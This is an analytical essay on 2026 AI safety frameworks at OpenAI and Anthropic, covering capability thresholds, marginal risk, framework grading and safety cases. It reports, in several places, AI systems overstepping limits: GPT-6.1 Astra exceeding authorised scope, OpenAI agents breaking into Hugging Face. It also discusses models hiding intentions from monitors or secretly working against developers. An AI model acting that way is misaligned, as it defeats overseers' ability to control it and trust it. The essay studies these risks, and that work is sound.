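| Rule | Fairly specific | Needs judgement |
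|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | No human intervention | "many" systems, "hardened" targets |
| OpenAI, release of a High model | Safeguards come first | risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | Users with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars; harm at least comparable to COVID-19 | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
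| Anthropic, automated AI research | Progress at twice the usual rate | "plausible", "substantially attributable" |

The last of these thresholds comes closest to a fixed number. Suppose in a normal year AI developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient. The effective scale of their models then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, and the scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automated research was a substantial cause of the extra growth. Two assessors could agree that the scale had grown 81-fold and still disagree about whether AI or a larger staff was responsible.

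### GPT-6 Astra and "cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, but gives no test scores or probability.

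A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. By the same calculation used for clean trials, a model that fails all ten independent attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the ability, which put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model was less capable. In the benzene case, by contrast, Justice Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

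Since a company can hardly ever rule anything out completely, it needs at least a rough idea of which possibilities are too unlikely to act on. Suppose unnecessary precautions would cost $100 million, and failing to take necessary ones would cost $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that the model is Critical, the precautions are worthwhile when:

*p* × $10 billion > (1 − *p*) × $100 million, so *p* > about 1%

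One assessor might put the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%. Both could truthfully say they cannot rule it out, but on these figures only the second should want the precautions.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

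On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the change to more evidence and further tests. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), the company used public and private benchmarks as well as expert assessments, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks. Because 100% is the highest possible score, it gives little idea of how much more the model can do.

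OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. The company limited the most powerful cyber tools to a restricted group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses.

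A Critical rating therefore did not prevent the release. Under the framework, OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risks, during development and before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

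Part of OpenAI's evidence concerned an incident in July, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Axios reports that OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and believed they would have prevented the break-in. That is useful evidence about one kind of failure, but a more capable model may fail in other ways.

OpenAI also had to work out many of its safeguards late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, noted that the company had not specified its responses to Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter security and monitoring for Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. If OpenAI had specified the safeguards in advance, outsiders could have checked whether it met its own standard before the release.

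### Mythos 5 and a reworded threshold

In June, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. However, the company's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are compatible. To cross the threshold, a model has to let a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model could be a great help to such a team without replacing the specialist. Suppose a team has a 0.1% chance of making a novel weapon alone, a 5% chance with a specialist and a 1% chance with the model:

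| Help available | Chance of success | Expected successes if ten teams try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| AI model | 1% | 0.1 |
| Specialist | 5% | 0.5 |

In this invented case, the model makes success ten times as likely but is still much less useful than the specialist. A limit on added risk might rule out releasing the model even though it has not crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic had changed this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published its judgement of Mythos 5. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Anthropic says in its log of policy changes that it revised the threshold to follow the danger more closely.

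The new wording may well be better, since it makes sense to test whether a model can replace scarce expertise if that expertise is the main obstacle to making a novel weapon. But significant help for well-resourced attackers sounds much closer to the old description than to the new one. The dates do not show that Anthropic changed the wording to suit Mythos 5, but a company that changes a threshold so soon before applying it should report the result under both versions.

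The policy doesn't specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet give such detail in advance, and that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. Neither "significantly uplift" nor "functionally substitute" expresses a probability. Internal experts write the assessment for the company's regular risk reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether it is adequate.

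Crossing the threshold would not automatically have stopped a release. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its existing protections to more kinds of request and advising policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced thieves, but does not promise to adopt them if its competitors don't.

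### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

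The tests in this case measured the model's behaviour, while OpenAI's cyber threshold concerns what a model can do. A model can be less capable than Astra and still be more dangerous if it often exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could therefore have good reason to withhold the newer model even if the two had the same capability ratings.

"Reliably" also needs a number, or at least an example. If a model stays within its authorised scope in 99.9% of tasks and people give it 10 million tasks a day, it exceeds that scope 10,000 times a day. *Managing frontier AI risk* does not specify what rate would be low enough, and describes OpenAI's standards mainly in terms of the evidence and reviews the company requires.

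OpenAI's decision to hold back a model it had been about to sell is good evidence that judgement can stop a release, since the company gave up revenue, at least temporarily. A company that looked only at its written capability thresholds might have released the model.

### Small steps from one model to the next

If a company measures a new model's marginal risk against the models already available, the result may be small even when the total risk is large. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe was 1% before any of the models existed, and a rule allows each release to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the current level:

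| Releases so far | Added by the latest | Total yearly chance | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 2% | 1 point |
| 10 | 0.2 points | 3% | 2 points |
| 20 | 0.2 points | 5% | 4 points |

Every model passes, although the total chance rises fivefold. Five companies that each released four models a year would produce that increase in one year. If the rule instead capped the total rise at 1 percentage point above the original level, the sixth release would fail. Regulators face the same problem when they compare a new hazard with a background that includes hazards they have already approved.

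A good argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that withdrawing it may barely reduce the risk if a rival's model stays on the market. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% with neither model on the market, 2.9% with only one and 3% with both. If only one company withdraws its model, the chance falls by just 0.1 percentage points, and its customers lose a useful product.

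But if both companies reason this way, neither withdraws. Together they could have lowered the chance by 2 points, twenty times what either could achieve alone. A company can correctly predict the effect of its own decision by comparing itself with competitors, but it cannot use that comparison to show that the total risk is acceptable.

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

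The policy also has some checks on the use of marginal risk. When Anthropic relies on it heavily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. The company promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from those competitors have already released. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

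The threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline. To judge whether a team would otherwise need a specialist, Anthropic suggests imagining a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A model that a rival released last month therefore cannot make the threshold harder to reach. A fixed date becomes less realistic as time passes, but it prevents the gradual climb shown in the table.

Requiring a danger to be new can cause the same problem at an earlier stage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only threats that are, among other things, plausible, measurable, severe and "net new". A danger that older models already pose might get no threshold, even if it is growing.

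### Grading twelve companies' frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. Their 65 weighted criteria, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations, their reasons and suggested improvements.

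Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table compares the median in each area with the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
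| Organising decisions | 20% | 75% |

Such a company would score 54% overall, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research. They have the least to gain from this in risk analysis, where some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state it as a probability and severity of harm, but found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it is or notice when it loosens. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could weaken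 standards across the industry.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI and based their criteria on a framework SaferAI had proposed. A company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. They also graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy. Even so, a low score for risk tolerance is easy to interpret, because an outsider can check whether a company has published a probability.

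Stelling and colleagues also wanted thresholds to include safety margins, since a dangerous ability could appear unexpectedly. Anthropic's first policy called for such a margin, a sixfold scaling buffer, so that a model that passed its tests could grow considerably before it became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it changed its policy to reflect this.

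The length of time that a margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. If effective scale grows ninefold each year, as in the earlier example, a sixfold margin lasts:

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months

If progress doubles in speed, the margin lasts only five months.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why margins are so hard to set. A model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems people use with it, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Their review, published in April, examines each stage of risk management and finds no stable scientific consensus. It also finds that AI companies' practices often differ from established risk management practices and may even undermine them.

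Ziosi and colleagues describe an established sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular risk. An AI company can follow that order, even without good methods for measuring a margin, by writing down what result would stop a release before it sees the results.

### Safety reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has added reviews that do not depend only on capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's November 2026 account, a model moves through three stages, which are research, use by employees and public release, and it needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model because the company cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave. Once more people can use the model, it becomes more important that the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves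 as its developers intend.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. As with an aircraft's control systems, this works less well if a single cause can defeat several layers at once. One layer is monitoring, which OpenAI acknowledges is harder when a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. It therefore tests both for bad behaviour and for how easily monitors can detect it.

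A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). A central system can stop such a job within 35 seconds of an order.

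Stelling and colleagues describe different arguments that a safety case can use, which help explain the year's decisions. Anthropic argued partly from inability, holding that Mythos 5 could not replace a specialist. OpenAI could not argue that way about Astra, so it had to show that its controls would prevent harm. It lacked sufficient evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra would behave as intended.

A single numerical limit might hide the fact that each kind of argument in a safety case needs its own evidence. But a safety case can include numbers. OpenAI could state how often a model exceeds its authorised scope in tests, how many of those attempts its monitors catch and what rate of uncaught attempts it would accept. Readers who disagreed with the release decision could then see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to take.

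### Who interprets the thresholds

Flexible thresholds let a company respond to dangers it did not anticipate, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. They also let it correct a poor description or replace a test that every new model passes. Companies do sometimes take precautions that require extra resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

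The same flexibility makes it easier to reach a convenient answer. Suppose an honest assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If a company can choose among three reasonable interpretations of its threshold, each with an independent 10% chance of this error, the chance that at least one clears the model is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

People under pressure to release a model may sincerely find the favourable interpretation more convincing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also make the final decision on its risk reports. The board must approve any amendment, and the company publishes it, so outsiders can at least see when the wording changes.

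California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development before safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the lawsuit cites 80 incidents as evidence of a loss of control. The alleged pressures could influence how a company interprets its own capability thresholds.

Outside assessors could reduce the conflict of interest. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal models, staff and monitoring systems. The organisations will examine, for example, whether a model might secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Their assessment is much better evidence than a company's summary of its own tests, but the conflict remains as long as OpenAI's leaders decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

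According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds. Developers would have to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose business to reckless competitors. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model that predicts text well may be safe or dangerous, and OpenAI says that a model's intelligence does not show whether people can control it.

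A simple experiment could show how much the present wording constrains assessors. Several independent assessors could receive the same evidence about Mythos 5 and apply both the old and the new threshold for novel weapons, without knowing what Anthropic had decided. If most agreed under each version, the wording would be precise enough to use without a probability. If they split evenly, the release would have depended mainly on who made the judgement.
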